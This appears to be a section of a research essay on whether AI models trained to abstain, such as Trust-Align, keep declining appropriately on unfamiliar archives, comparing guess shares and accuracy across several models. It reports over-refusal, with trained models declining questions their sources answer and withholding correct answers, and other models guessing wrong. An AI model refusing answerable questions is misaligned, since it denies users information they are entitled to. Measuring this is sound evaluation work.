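Most archive owners would rather download a model already trained to abstain than train one themselves. The DeclineCraft result tests whether this works, though Thakur and colleagues don't present it that way. Trust-Align appeared in 2025 and the Minecraft questions date from 2026, so the model had not been trained on them. It declined to answer almost as readily on the new corpus as before. It also still refused too often, and this may even have been worse on unfamiliar material, where passages about creepers and horse armour are less like the evidence it was trained to accept.

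*R-Tuning* reports a more favorable result for questions without retrieval. Its models also declined appropriately on datasets they were not trained on, so the paper describes refusal as a skill that transfers between tasks. Those datasets still contained public questions of the usual kinds, so the result is weak evidence for questions about a diary.

MusicTwins is the closest test on personal records. It tested trained refusals on people absent from its training data. Correct refusals became more common, but the test was too small to rule out chance.

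A single model can also abstain in one use but not in another. Gemini 3 Flash usually abstained on the unanswerable Minecraft questions but almost never on the canary questions from do Rosario and colleagues, perhaps partly because it could answer many of them correctly. Cohere's models look more consistent. Command A with search abstained on most of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, and on a test of recall, Command A+ has the third-lowest guess share in Artificial Analysis' list, at 14%.

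A sensible precaution is to test any borrowed model on the archive itself and count how often it refuses, both when the letters contain the answer and when they don't.

### Training weighed against breadth

The guess shares support the view that training decides how honest a model is. Carbon, Opus 5.5 and Astra are all general models that know a great deal, yet their guess shares run from 11% to 59%, so breadth can't explain the difference. Trust-Align is cleaner evidence, because its base model had the same pretraining and abstained less than half as often.

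The breadth of a collection has had a much smaller effect where researchers have measured it. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, replacing current Wikipedia with the open web lowered abstention by 3.7 points. By contrast, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-Next differed by 70 points in DeclineCraft with the same wiki to search and thinking off. But Xie and colleagues varied only what the models could search, and the breadth of the pretraining data might matter more.

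The training view has a further difficulty. A model can become more honest by declining more questions or by choosing better which ones to decline, and specialised tuning has so far mainly achieved the first. Choosing better depends on whether the model has any internal sign that it lacks the answer, and that sign may come from pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues' tiny model, for example, was less confident about people outside its corpus before anybody had trained it to abstain. If narrow pretraining makes the sign clearer, a corpus-only model might decline fewer questions overall for the same number of correct refusals, and so withhold fewer correct answers. Carbon's 58% accuracy and 11% guess share suggest that a general model can choose well too, but Google has changed too many things between models for outsiders to know why.

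Someone choosing a general model for an archive has to decide before that question is settled. Claude Fable 5.1 would rank above both Gemini models on accuracy alone, but it gives wrong answers to 22% of the questions, compared with about 5% for Carbon.
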